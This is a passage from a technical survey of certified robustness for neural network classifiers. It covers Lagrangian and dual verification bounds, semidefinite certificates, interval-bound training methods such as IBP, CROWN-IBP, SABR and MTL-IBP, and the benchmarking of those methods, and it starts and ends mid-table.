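|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 1/4 | 3.5 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | −3.5 |

When the multiplier is 0, nothing connects the neurons to the input, and the result is the interval bound. At 1/2, the result is the bound from the linear program. At 1, the multiplier is so large that the maximum occurs with both z values at −2, where the penalty term increases the objective.

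To find a good multiplier, the verifier measures how far the current maximum violates the equation. Just above μ = 0, the maximum occurs at z₁ + z₂ = 4 and x₁ = 1, although the true sum is 2x₁ = 2. The bound falls at a rate equal to this mismatch, 2 per unit of μ. Beyond μ = 1/2, the maximum occurs at z₁ + z₂ = −4, the mismatch is 6 in the other direction, and the bound rises by 6 per unit. The bound is convex in the multipliers because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in them. A descent method with suitable step sizes therefore approaches the best multipliers, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound.

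When the multiplier is exactly 1/2, the values z = 2 and z = −2 are equally good. Mixing them 3 to 1 gives an average input of 1 and an average output of 1.5, the point where the linear program reached its minimum. Mixtures of points on the ReLU's graph fill the triangle around it, so even the best multipliers give only the linear program's bound on a ReLU network, as Dvijotham and colleagues proved.

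The method's advantage is that it also handles sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling layers, as well as limits on how many pixels an attacker may change. On MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, the proved bound on the error rate nearly matched the error rate that attacks achieved for perturbations up to about 2/255. The same study gave the first useful bounds on CIFAR-10, for an adversarially trained network that was not very accurate.

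### Wong and Kolter's dual network

A year earlier, Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, had shown how to get usable multipliers from a single backward pass. They took the dual of the linear program that relaxes each unstable ReLU to a triangle. The constraints on the multipliers in this dual have the form of another network, which runs from the output back to the input.

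Let Wᵢ and bᵢ be the weights and biases of layer i, for i from 1 to k − 1, and let c be the vector that subtracts one rival's score from the correct class's score. The dual network starts at the output with

νₖ = −c

and then moves back one layer at a time:

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ νᵢ₊₁

The transposed matrix Wᵢᵀ carries values from the layer's outputs to its inputs, as it does in backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. Each neuron then turns its ν̂ into ν according to its range from l to u:

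- If the neuron is always off, ν = 0.
- If it is always on, ν = ν̂.
- If it is unstable and ν̂ is positive, ν = ν̂ · u/(u − l).
- If it is unstable and ν̂ is negative, ν = αν̂, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Backpropagation passes all or nothing through a ReLU, whereas the dual network passes a fraction through an unstable one. The bound on the margin is then

J = −Σ νᵢ₊₁ · bᵢ − x · ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l · max(ν, 0)

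where ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of ν̂₁ and the last sum covers only the unstable neurons. The third term is the most that a perturbation of the image can take away. The last term, which is never positive, is the cost of the triangles. For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of ν̂₁ replaces the sum of absolute values.

On the running example, the pass starts with ν = −1. Both output weights are −1, so ν̂ = (1, 1) at the hidden layer. Both neurons are unstable, with u/(u − l) = 2/4, so ν = (1/2, 1/2). The transposed first layer then gives ν̂₁ = (1, 0), and

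J = 2.5 − 0 − 1 − 2 = −0.5

The multipliers of 1/2 are the best in the table above, and the pass computed them without a search. In a deeper network, one pass usually doesn't find the best multipliers, and the choice of α matters. Wong and Kolter also set α to u/(u − l), which makes the whole pass linear. The arithmetic is then the same as for the backward linear bounds described earlier, with α as the slope of the line below the ReLU.

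Computing the ranges l and u for the hidden layers requires one pass for every input pixel and one for every unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter said this step scaled worst of any part of their method, and it made the method infeasible for full-size photographs.

They could train a network by gradient descent to make J large, because J changes smoothly enough with the weights. Their MNIST network, trained this way for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, had an accuracy of 98.2% on clean images and 95.9% under PGD, and a certified accuracy of 94.2%. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had an accuracy of 98.9% on clean images and 18.3% under PGD, and a certified accuracy of 0%. Concurrent work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang on networks with a single hidden layer gave the only other guarantee at that radius, a certified accuracy of 65%. Their own training took about five hours on one GPU. On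 SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the certified accuracy was only 59.3% at a radius of 0.01, so the method was far from solving harder image problems.

The bound can also screen inputs after training. If J is positive for the predicted class, the input cannot be a correctly classified image that was perturbed within ε to change its prediction. Flagging all other inputs catches every such attack, but also some harmless images.

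### Learning to predict the multipliers

The multipliers in the 2018 relaxation are unconstrained, so even a neural network's rough predictions of them give a valid bound. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, used this to train an image classifier, the predictor, together with a second network, the verifier. The verifier takes the correct label and the predictor's activations on an unperturbed image, and outputs the multipliers. A fixed formula turns these into a bound, and each training step adjusts both networks to lower a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty on the bound.

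A poorly trained verifier network can loosen the bound but cannot produce a false certificate, because the bound is valid even when the multipliers are poor. The method also avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each training image, because the verifier network learns what the solutions for different images have in common.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
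|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 98.8% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 79.6% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 83.4% | 66.9% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 48.6% | 32.7% | 26.7% |

The best MNIST result took 20 minutes of training, compared with Wong and Kolter's five hours on a slightly slower GPU. The CIFAR-10 network was the first with a useful guarantee at that radius, but its clean accuracy was well below the 73.7% that ordinary training of the same design reached.

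Dvijotham and colleagues also trained with every multiplier fixed at zero, which amounts to using interval bounds. When both versions trained on the bound alone, the best learned multipliers raised certified accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6% on MNIST, from 54.1% to 58.5% on SVHN and from 27.8% to 29.2% on CIFAR-10. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) called the gap surprisingly small in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* and wrote that it was still unclear whether training needs tighter bounds. A predictor trained on interval bounds adapts to them, so better multipliers improve the bounds less.

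### Lagrangian decomposition

The multipliers matter much more for a network that is already trained, and researchers later looked for faster ways to optimise them. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, start from the triangle relaxation and split each hidden neuron's input into two copies, one for the value that the preceding layer produces and one for the value that the activation function receives. The two copies should be equal, and the verifier applies multipliers only to the difference between them.

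Lagrangian decomposition keeps each activation together with the linear layer after it, so it needs no multipliers for the activation equations. In the running example with μ = 1/2, the earlier relaxation gives a bound of 3 when the multiplier λ on the ReLU equations is 1 and 7 when λ is 0, while decomposition always gives 3. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for a ReLU network and the same μ, their bound is at least as tight as the earlier one for any λ. The two bounds are equal when the multipliers are optimal, so the advantage of decomposition is that a verifier gets a good bound faster.

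They tested the bounds inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per problem. The table shows the share of problems left unsolved.

| Bounding method | Base network | Wider network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial linear-programming solver | 10.6% | 50.7% | 54.0% |
| Multipliers as in Dvijotham and colleagues | 6.5% | 20.0% | 9.6% |
| Decomposition with the better of its two solvers | 5.8% | 18.0% | 6.8% |

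The improvement over the commercial solver is partly due to hardware. That solver ran on one processor and handled the subproblems one after another, while the multiplier methods handled hundreds at once on a GPU. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both methods used a GPU, and the difference there is modest.

Better multipliers cannot give decomposition a tighter bound than the linear program, because each neuron is still constrained only by its own range. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the box of ranges with a zonotope, the shape that results from applying a linear map to a box. In the running example, the ranges allow (z₁, z₂) to be anywhere in the square where both values lie between −2 and 2. The values that real inputs can produce form a smaller diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0)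 and (0, −2). Over this diamond the two ReLUs add up to at most 2, so even with every multiplier at zero the proved margin is 0.5, which is exact.

Maximising over a zonotope for a whole layer is as hard as verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is NP-hard. Jordan and colleagues therefore grouped neurons in pairs. The maximum for a pair is always at a corner of its two-dimensional zonotope, at a point where its boundary crosses an axis, or at the origin, so the verifier only has to check these few points. Near the end of the run, the method merges pairs into larger groups and passes them to an exact solver.

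On a small convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.12, the zonotope method certified 52.6% of images in 38 seconds on average, and decomposition with boxes certified 16.6% in 6 seconds. β-CROWN, part of the tool that later won VNN-COMP, certified 72.7% in 7 seconds. This shows that computing many fast bounds can certify more images than computing one slow bound. It doesn't show that β-CROWN's individual bounds are tighter, because β-CROWN uses branch and bound and the zonotope method did not. The β in β-CROWN stands for the Lagrange multipliers on the constraints that branching adds.

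### First-order semidefinite certification

A verifier can also price the quadratic description of the ReLU used in semidefinite relaxation: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. In the running example, put a positive price γ on the equation for each neuron and drop the two inequalities. The verifier now maximises

y₁ + y₂ − γy₁(y₁ − z₁) − γy₂(y₂ − z₂)

For given z values, each neuron contributes at most (1 + γz)²/(4γ). Adding the two contributions and substituting x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ for the z values gives

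1/(2γ) + x₁ + γ(x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ 1 + γ + 1/(2γ)

At γ = 1 the bound is 2.5 and the proved margin is 0, so the certificate fails. At γ = 0.71 the bound is 2.41 and the margin is 0.09, so it succeeds. The bound of 2.41 is the semidefinite bound from the previous section, and the value of γ is now all we need to write down its proof.

In a large network, the penalised objective is a quadratic function of all N activations. Maximising it directly is still hard, but an eigenvalue gives an upper bound. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, rescale every activation to lie between −1 and 1 and place the activations, after a leading 1, in a vector v. The objective is then a constant plus ½ v · Mv, where the constant and the symmetric matrix M depend on the prices. Since v has N + 1 entries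 of size at most 1, its squared length is at most N + 1. In its simplest form, the bound is

constant + ½(N + 1) × (largest eigenvalue of M, or 0 if that is negative)

The verifier adjusts the multipliers to lower this value. It can estimate the largest eigenvalue using only products of M with a vector, each of which takes about as much work as a few passes through the network. It never stores M, so memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas a standard semidefinite solver would need about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 neurons. An estimate that was too low would make the certificate unsound, so the final step computes the eigenvalue with an exact decomposition. On a large convolutional network, the decomposition takes 5 minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for the estimate.

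Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on networks not trained to be easy to verify. The table gives results for 500 test images, with PGD as the attack.

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by the linear program | Certified by the semidefinite method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 10,000 neurons | 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, about 10,000 neurons | 2/255 | 74.2% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
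| CIFAR-10, about 20,000 neurons | 2/255 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

On the MNIST network, the linear program could prove almost none of the images robust, even though at least 87.8% of them were. Nearly all of its failures were therefore due to a loose bound. The improved bounds take up to three hours per image to compute on a GPU. They also loosen as networks grow. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under PGD is 13 percentage points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network and 31 on the larger one.

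### Pricing the decision boundary

The methods so far fix a ball and bound the margin inside it. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, instead ask how far an image x₀ is from the nearest input on the decision boundary. Let f be the margin against one rival class, so that f(x) = 0 on the boundary between the two. With a single price η on that equation,

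½ (distance to the boundary)² ≥ smallest value over all x of ½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x)

Any η gives a valid bound, but f is a neural network, so the minimum on the right may be hard to find. Limiting the curvature of f solves this problem. Suppose the second derivative of f in every direction lies between −K and K. The squared-distance term has curvature 1, so the sum is convex when η lies between −1/K and 1/K. A descent method can then find the global minimum.

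For the one-input function f(x) = 1 − x²/2 with x₀ = 0, the expression to minimise is η + (1 − η)x²/2. Its minimum is η when η is between 0 and 1, and it has no minimum for larger η. The best multiplier is therefore η = 1, which proves that the boundary is at least √2 away, and this is its exact distance. A more sharply curved f would require a smaller multiplier and could reduce the certified distance.

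This approach needs smooth activation functions such as sigmoid or softplus, because a ReLU's slope jumps at zero. Singla and Feizi compute K from the weights alone. For deep networks the result is loose unless training keeps it small, so they add K to the training loss as a penalty. On a three-layer sigmoid network for MNIST, a small penalty raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 0% to 88.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.7%.

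Sometimes the certificate is exact. If the minimising x lies on the decision boundary, it is provably the closest point on the boundary with that rival. This happened for 44% of MNIST test images on a two-layer network and 20% on a four-layer one. (Dvijotham and colleagues had proved a related result: for a smooth network with one hidden layer and a small enough ℓ2 ball, a simple gradient iteration converges to the exact worst case.)

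On two-layer MNIST networks, the reported certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 was 69.8%, compared with 45.0% for the best competing method. With four layers, it fell to 53.2%. The 69.8% figure is probably too high, because by default the certificates covered only the runner-up class, and a complete certificate has to rule out all nine other classes. The sample also had only 150 correctly classified images.

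### Pricing sensitivity during training

Multipliers can also enforce a constraint on the classifier itself. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti, 2020) minimises the training loss subject to a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The multiplier on this constraint varies over the input space. The best function satisfies a Poisson equation, like the one for steady heat flow, with the multiplier as the conductivity. The multiplier is zero where the slope is below the limit, so it smooths the function only where the constraint binds and leaves the fit to the data unchanged elsewhere.

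To compute the solution, Krishnan and colleagues represent the input space by a graph of points and alternate between updating the function and updating the multipliers. They also prove that, for any required level of performance on unperturbed data, sensitivity has a minimum that depends only on the loss function and the data distribution. Reducing sensitivity below this minimum necessarily worsens performance on unperturbed data.

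### What "Lagrangian network" can mean

The term "Lagrangian network" has no settled meaning in work on provable defences, and no established certified defence has that name. It would best describe Wong and Kolter's dual network or the verifier network in predictor-verifier training, since both produce Lagrange multipliers. In the title of the paper by Jordan and colleagues, "Lagrangian" describes the method used to verify ordinary ReLU networks.

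Despite the similar name, the "Lagrangian neural networks" used in physics are unrelated to certifying classifiers. In mechanics, the Lagrangian of a simple system is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, and it determines how the system moves. A Lagrangian neural network learns this function from observed motion and derives equations of motion from it.

Hamiltonian-inspired classifiers are closer to the subject, because they process an input by letting it evolve under equations modelled on mechanics, and their designers appeal to the stability of those equations. *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies this approach to classifiers for graph data. A purely Hamiltonian system provably conserves energy, but this does not limit how far apart two trajectories that start close together can end up. For example, two pendulums balanced almost upright can have nearly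 the same energy and still fall to opposite sides.

Contraction is a stronger property, and *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (2022) builds it into the equations. In a contractive system, any two trajectories approach each other over time, so the effect of a small input change on the internal state shrinks. Contraction alone doesn't certify the prediction for a particular image, because the final layer may amplify the remaining difference. The prediction is safe only if the margin is larger than the largest possible change in the scores.

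## Training networks that convex relaxations can certify

How much a verifier can prove about a network depends heavily on how the network was trained. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The first, trained with ordinary adversarial training, classified 88.2% of clean test images correctly, and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. Yet branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of a sample of 500 images. The second used certified training, with interval bounds included in the loss. Its accuracy was lower, at 81.6% on clean images and 70.7% under AutoAttack, but the same verifier certified 64.4% of the sample.

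### What adversarial training leaves out

A small change to the running example shows why withstanding attacks is not enough. Put a weight w, between 0 and 1, on the second input:

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) − ReLU(x₁ − wx₂)

The original network has w = 1. For every w in this range the true worst-case margin is 0.5, reached on the edge x₁ = 1, where the two ReLUs add up to 2 because the wx₂ terms cancel. The interval bound cannot account for this cancellation. It takes each ReLU's maximum to be 1 + w and adds the two, so it proves a margin of only 0.5 − 2w. This bound is −1.5 at w = 1 and positive only when w is below 1/4.

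Adversarial training moves the input to the edge x₁ = 1 and computes the gradient there. The margin at that point doesn't depend on w, so the gradient with respect to w is zero and w stays at 1. Training on the interval bound lowers w, because every reduction improves the bound. This makes the network easy to certify but no more robust.

A small w also makes the network use x₂ less, which reduces accuracy if x₂ helps to tell the classes apart elsewhere in the input space. Much of the accuracy loss from certified training probably comes from shrinking weights that are harmless but worsen the bound.

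Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured the same gap on MNIST in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. After adversarial training at radius 0.3, a convolutional network kept 91.0% accuracy under PGD, but the best of five relaxations certified only 11.9% of test images. Training the same architecture with any of the five relaxations raised the certified share to between 69.8% and 86.8%.

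### IBP training

Wong and Kolter's method of training on the bound from their dual network was slow. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that plain interval bounds could give better results with much less computation. For each training image, the method works as follows.

1. Push the perturbation ball through the network as a box, up to the last hidden layer.
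2. Compute a lower bound mᵢ on the margin against each rival class i. The method subtracts the two scores before it applies the intervals, which keeps shared terms from counting twice. Suppose the correct score is y + 1 and the rival's is y, with y between 0 and 2. Separate bounds on the scores give a margin of at least 1 − 2 = −1, while subtracting first gives exactly 1.
3. Form a list of worst-case scores, with 0 for the correct class and −mᵢ for each rival.
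4. Apply the usual cross-entropy loss to these scores, which gives log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Cross-entropy falls as any margin rises, and no input in the ball has a margin below mᵢ, so the loss computed from these bounds is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The running example has a single rival class, so its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). This is 0.08 at the centre of the box, 0.47 at the true worst case and 1.70 at the interval bound of m = −1.5.

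The full training loss is a mixture:

κ × (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers it, to 1/2 in these experiments. The radius ε starts at 0 and grows slowly to its final value. In an untrained network the box widens at every layer, so the full radius would produce a very large loss before the network had learned anything. Gowal and colleagues tried training without the gradual increase of ε and found that it was necessary. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues later shortened this phase by using starting weights that keep the boxes from growing with depth. The final training radius can exceed the test radius. For example, the best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

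On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and 2 minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. The table shows how tight the interval bounds had become by the end of training. The exact solver ran for up to ten minutes per image and switched to a linear program if it had not finished by then.

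| Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified by intervals alone | Certified by the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.2% | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.5% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

On these networks, interval bounds certify nearly all the examples that an exact solver can, except at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, where training does less to tighten the bounds. Wong and Kolter's approach did better only at that radius, with 53.9%.

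Huan Zhang and colleagues report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that, according to Gowal's team, the network behind the CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255 was trained with a loss that also included a PGD attack term. Without that term, certified accuracy was 27.1%. Including the attack therefore added about five points, several years before combining attacks and bounds in training became standard.

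Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They certified 6.1% of images at radius 1/255, compared with the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing, but clean accuracy was only 16.0%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training. Xie and Alanwar (2026) have since applied interval training to small sequence models in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. Their certificates hold however many times a perturbed stretch of context repeats.

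### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter bound where doing so takes little computation. It gets the ranges of the hidden neurons from interval arithmetic, so it needs only one of CROWN's backward passes, the one from the margin to the input. In the running example, the interval ranges of the hidden neurons are exact, so CROWN-IBP proves the same margin as CROWN, −0.5, and the loss is 0.97 instead of 1.70.

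Training uses a mixture of the two bounds:

β × (CROWN-IBP margin) + (1 − β) × (interval margin)

The weight β starts at 1 and usually falls to 0 as ε grows, so that training ends on interval bounds alone. The tighter bound stabilises early training, when interval bounds are loosest. This method gave a certified accuracy of 33.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas interval training without the PGD term had reached 26.5% when interval bounds were also used for certification.

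Oddly, the best schedule ends by discarding the better bound. Dvijotham and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained with learned Lagrange multipliers, which beat plain interval bounds by surprisingly little.

### Why loose bounds train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used in its training. The relaxations were IBP, CROWN, CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1, DeepZ and hBox. DeepZ uses parallel upper and lower lines, while hBox uses interval bounds for unstable neurons and exact linear relations for the rest. To score tightness, they plotted the share of images certified at each radius on an ordinary MNIST network and took the area under the curve. A higher score in the table means a tighter relaxation.

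| Relaxation | Tightness | Bound continuous in the weights? | Sensitivity to the weights | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

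The loosest relaxation produced the best network in both columns. The only exception across all the datasets and network designs tested was a small win for CROWN-IBP on a dataset of clothing images.

hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies, on any network, so the network that does best under IBP does at least as well under hBox. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Since training with hBox did give worse results, the cause must be that gradient descent fails to find the good weights, rather than tightness itself. Jovanović and colleagues traced this failure to two properties of the bounds.

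Continuity is the simpler one. CROWN gives an unstable ReLU a lower line of slope 0 when its input range lies mostly below zero, and of slope 1 otherwise. Consider an output 1 + ReLU(x + w), where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. The true minimum is 1 for every w from −1 to 1. When w is at or just below 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and proves this exact value. When w is just above 0, it uses slope 1 and proves only a lower bound of w, so the bound drops abruptly from 1 to nearly 0 as w passes 0. The gradient of the bound is zero just below 0 and gives no sign of the drop, so gradient descent can step across it. Interval arithmetic gives the correct value of 1 throughout. A large network can have such a discontinuity at every unstable neuron.

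The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If all the first-layer weights shift by an amount δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on δ. The next layer's ranges depend on these slopes and are used to compute further slopes, so the bound becomes a quotient of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the theoretical upper limit on the degree is 60,000. The actual curve may be much simpler, but plots from an MNIST network show the jumps and bends that the theory predicts. Such functions have many local optima where gradient descent can stop.

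The table fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since every tight relaxation in it has at least one of the two defects and other differences could be responsible. Jovanović and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by deliberately loosening IBP. Widening the intervals before each ReLU by a fixed amount lowered certified accuracy on MNIST to 73.4%. They then made the widening vary with the bounds. This version was never looser than the fixed one but introduced jumps. With few jumps, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%, so the extra tightness mattered more than the lost continuity. With many jumps, training failed altogether and certified accuracy fell to 11.3%. When the widening was slight, jumps made almost no difference.

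So discontinuity can ruin training, but how much it matters depends on the setting. Repairing the tight relaxations was also difficult. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1 removed one kind of jump but created another, and removing both kinds made the bound much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Training can smooth the loss that the relaxation produces instead of repairing the relaxation itself. Stefan Balauca and colleagues do this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) by replacing the loss at weights θ with its average over random Gaussian shifts of θ. Averaging turns abrupt jumps in the loss into slopes that gradient descent can follow.

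Computing this average exactly is impossible for a real network, so they tested two approximations. PGPE evaluates the loss at randomly shifted weights and infers an update direction from the loss values alone. It doesn't need gradients, so it also works for relaxations that have none, but it requires a lot of computation. RGS averages the gradients at shifted weights and requires much less computation.

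The cliff in the CROWN example shows that averaging gradients, the version that takes less compute, can smooth out bends in the bound but not jumps. The bound's slope is 0 to the left of w = 0 and 1 to the right, so the averaged gradient points right, towards the drop. PGPE compares the bound's values on both sides, so it detects that the bound is lower on the right.

With either method, tight relaxations surpassed the previous best results for the same network design in many settings. This supports the view that optimisation was the obstacle. However, tight relaxations have not replaced interval bounds, which De Palma still describes as the most successful option for certified training in 2026.

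### Losses between an attack and a bound

The current leading methods still use the interval bound but rely on it less. The training loss doesn't have to be a valid bound, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so training can use a value in between.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), applies interval bounds only to a small box inside the original ball. It runs PGD to find an adversarial input, then places a box of radius αε as close to that input as the ball allows. The reasoning is that most of the ball is irrelevant to the worst case, while the interval error grows with the size of the box. Training on CIFAR-10 takes about 7 hours on a single older GPU.

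CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, from a paper by De Palma, Rudy Bunel and colleagues, *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), get a similar effect by averaging. Write m_adv for the margins at the input that PGD finds, m_IBP for the interval bounds on the margins and L for the loss:

CC-IBP: L( (1 − α) m_adv + α m_IBP )

MTL-IBP: (1 − α) L(m_adv) + α L(m_IBP)

CC-IBP averages the two margins and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP averages the two losses. In the running example, m_IBP = −1.5, and m_adv = 0.5 because PGD normally finds the true worst case. The table gives the losses for α = 1/2.

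| Loss | Margin | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| CC-IBP | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| SABR, with a box of half the radius | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.5 and −1.5, separately | 1.09 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.70 |

SABR and CC-IBP agree exactly for this network because both use a margin of 0.5 − 2α for every α. In a deeper network, the interval error is not proportional to the size of the box, so the two differ. The MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss at the same α, because the loss is convex and the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average.

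All three are what De Palma and colleagues call expressive losses. An expressive loss has a parameter α between 0 and 1, and it increases continuously from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the bound's loss at α = 1. The true worst-case loss lies between these two, so for each image some value of α gives exactly the right loss. That value is unknown and differs between images, so in practice researchers tune a single α for all of them.

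The same α also has different effects in different losses. In the running example with α = 1/2, CC-IBP's gradient weights the attack and the interval bound equally, while MTL-IBP puts about 68% of its gradient on the interval bound because the logistic loss is steeper where the margin is worse. MTL-IBP also keeps a substantial gradient on a poor bound when CC-IBP's averaged margin is already large enough to make its gradient small. MTL-IBP should therefore produce networks that are easier to certify, and CC-IBP should preserve more clean accuracy. Later experiments at 2/255 found this pattern.

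The best values of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied it from 0.05 down to 0.0005 in a related loss on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean accuracy kept rising, but certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply once the loss put too little weight on the bounds.

Networks trained with a small α need a powerful verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.4% with fast incomplete bounds and 63.2% with branch and bound. At 8/255, where training requires a larger share of interval loss, these figures were 34.6% and 35.4%. Much of the progress at the small radius therefore comes from better verifiers, which can now handle networks that are only moderately easy to certify.

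### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

De Palma's 2026 method is meant to recover some of the clean accuracy that certified training loses. It uses distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same design as the student and is adversarially trained, like the network at the start of this section that was almost impossible to certify.

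The student, called CC-Dist, trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in the last hidden layer. The penalty has to cover the whole ball, so the method computes a range for each neuron in that layer by mixing its value under attack with its interval bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. If the range runs from l to u and the teacher's value on the clean image is t, the neuron adds

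max( (l − t)², (u − t)² )

to the penalty. This keeps both ends of the range close to what the teacher computes.

Averaged over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed. Teachers with ordinary training gave worse results, so the student benefits from the teacher's robustness and not only from its label predictions.

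Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, trains the student's class probabilities on an attacked image to match the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. A separate IBP term, which doesn't use the teacher, trains the student to be certifiable. In their own side-by-side test at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of images and CC-Dist certified 59.8%. Most of this gap probably comes from tuning, because they ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it had reached 64.4% in De Palma's own experiments.

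### What fair tuning changed

Problems of this kind occur throughout the literature. Each of these methods has many settings, such as the learning rate, the length of the gradual increase in ε and the weight on each loss, and researchers have usually tuned their own method more carefully than the older ones they compared it with.

In *CTBENCH* (2024), Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev implemented the main certified training methods in one library and tuned all of them systematically. Almost every method beat its published results, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.3% for plain IBP and 35.4% for MTL-IBP.

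*CTBENCH* still compared one network per method, chosen mainly for its certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this is misleading when every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, the set of its networks that no other network of that method beats on one accuracy without doing worse on the other. An automated search over all settings at once used 300 training runs per method and benchmark to find these fronts. They scored candidates with fast incomplete bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on the finalists for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

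Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. Each cell for Kaulen and colleagues shows the point on the front that they matched to the *CTBENCH* result.

| Method | Figures from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | *CTBENCH* | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
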